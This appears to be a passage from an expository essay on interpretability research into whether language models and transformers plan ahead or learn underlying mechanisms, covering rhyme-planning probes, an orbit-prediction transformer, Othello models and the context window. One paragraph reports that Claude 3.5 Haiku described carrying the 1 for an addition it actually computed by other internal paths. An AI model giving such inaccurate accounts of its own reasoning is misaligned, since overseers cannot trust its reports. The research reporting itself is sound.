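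*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models completing couplets. The probes predicted the rhyme much better from the last word of the first line and from the line break than from positions within the second line. Information about the rhyme appeared at the line break only in larger models. This agrees with the Haiku result about where a plan might be, but the line break could also just hold a copy of the sound the model had processed, without a plan for any particular word.

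Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for Haiku's mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. When he inserted a word's feature at the line break, the model wrote that word as the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme six words later did not change. He then replaced all the activity at the line break with that from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This second test did not use a tool for finding features, so a poor tool can't explain its result. However, these models are small, and the result fits the finding that such planning appears as models get larger.

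Planning is also unusually easy to test in rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a search for similar planning sites in code and cooking text. The models had distinct features for rhyming sounds, probably because poems and nursery rhymes are common in their training text, but no comparable features for types of code or food. Without them, the method can't locate a plan even if there is one. We therefore don't know whether a model writing the first line of a program already represents later parts of the program.

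Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, one reason why planning is slow to develop. During ordinary training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, so if it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it never has to continue from that mistake. Training by reward on the model's own output would make it continue from such mistakes, and might create more pressure to plan.

### A transformer trained on orbits

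A model can also predict well without learning the mechanism that produces what it predicts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the orbits of new planets very accurately. One hundred steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from repeating the planet's last known position.

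The simulation used Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further on a small number of forces and examined how it filled in the rest. If it already represented the relevant quantities, a few examples should have been enough. Its predictions for our solar system were poor. When the researchers fitted formulas to its predictions for five samples of other systems, they got five different formulas, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the formula fitted to its predictions was Newton's law every time.

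The control had an advantage, since a small planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and can't be worked out from the positions. But this doesn't explain the poor predictions for our solar system, because the researchers had scaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and it still produced a nonsensical law.

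Transformers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello almost always made legal moves. When they were then trained on new tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Learning the game still helped them judge which player had more pieces. The transformer trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch, so it must have retained something about the board beyond the list of legal moves.

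A negative result of this kind applies only to the mechanism being tested, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. The orbit transformer may use another description that predicts positions equally well. Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits before Newton explained those shapes. The transformer can also take each predicted position back in as input, so it is a runnable model of orbits in the sense used here, although it can't answer questions about forces.

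Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It learned only a rough map, which would have made distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. Their transformer then learned to fit ellipses and continue them, as Kepler did.

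To get something closer to Newton, they had to shorten the stretch of past positions that the transformer could use. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

Suppose a planet moves from 10.0 to 10.9 along one axis in one time step. Without gravity, it would reach 11.8 next. If it reaches only 11.7, gravity accounts for the missing 0.1. A transformer that sees only the last few positions has to work out this correction to predict the next one, and Liu and colleagues found representations of force inside such a transformer. A transformer given a long record of positions can fit a curve instead. Liu and colleagues used idealised orbits and knew which law they wanted the transformer to learn, so their result shows that transformers can learn mechanics under the right conditions, but it doesn't show that they often do.

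### What the context window adds

The context window is the text that a model can use at one time. The weights hold correlations from training and do not change during a session, while the window holds information specific to the current case. For example, the orbit transformer used the start of a sequence to determine whether the positions were a week or six months apart, and the early positions to determine which orbit it was dealing with. With the same weights, it could continue sequences from solar systems that were not in its training data.

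A language model with frozen weights does not retain what it learned from the context window. It starts its next session with only its trained correlations, unless someone supplies the earlier text again.

A prompt doesn't always elicit knowledge that a language model's weights contain. Vafa and colleagues gave three general language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. In the published prompt, one known value is 0.0000291, at a squared distance of about 728 from the sun. Multiplying the two and dividing the result by the squared distance at any other position gives the missing force there. The models' answers were mostly poor, although their training text almost certainly included Newton's law many times. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer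 models may do better.

Adjusting to context does not by itself show explicit anticipation, because a policy can take the whole context window as its input, as Block's conversation machine does. If a user asks for a rhyme with "grab it" and then rules out animals, a model that avoids "rabbit" may have revised a plan or may only have responded to a longer prompt. Researchers could distinguish these by checking whether the ban on animals weakens the "rabbit" features at the line break and strengthens the "habit" features, and whether reversing those changes makes the model write "rabbit".

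The window also allows a model to plan in writing. If it writes down possible steps before answering, those steps become part of its input, and it can work from a situation that it has only described. However, what a model writes about its reasoning may not match its internal computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the standard method of carrying the 1. Internally, it had estimated the sum along one path while computing the last digit along another.

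### Which kinds have evidence

The table covers preparation inside the models, leaving out plans that they write down.

| Kind | Evidence so far | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Computing a result before any output needs it | Small transformers on an artificial task; a slight benefit in GPT-2 and a larger one in bigger Pythia models |
| State, with a later word as the goal | Edits to the representation change both the later word and the words before it | Claude 3.5 Haiku, in some rhyming couplets; Qwen-3 14B, mainly for the word just before |
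| State, by comparing predicted outcomes | None in these studies | Untested |
| Payoff | None in these studies | Untested |
| Sensory | None in these studies | Untested |

Language models that developers have also trained with rewards could plausibly anticipate payoffs. But the estimate of reward may exist only in a separate component during training, as with actor-critic agents. To test for this, a researcher would need to find a reward estimate inside the finished model, change it, and see whether the model then chose differently.

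Sensory anticipation would require a model to compare its forecast with the token that arrives. During training, the developers' software makes this comparison outside the network. In use, a model could make it internally whenever a person writes something unexpected. To test for this, researchers could look for internal activity that tracks the probability the model had assigned to the last token, then suppress that activity and see whether the model responds differently to unexpected tokens.
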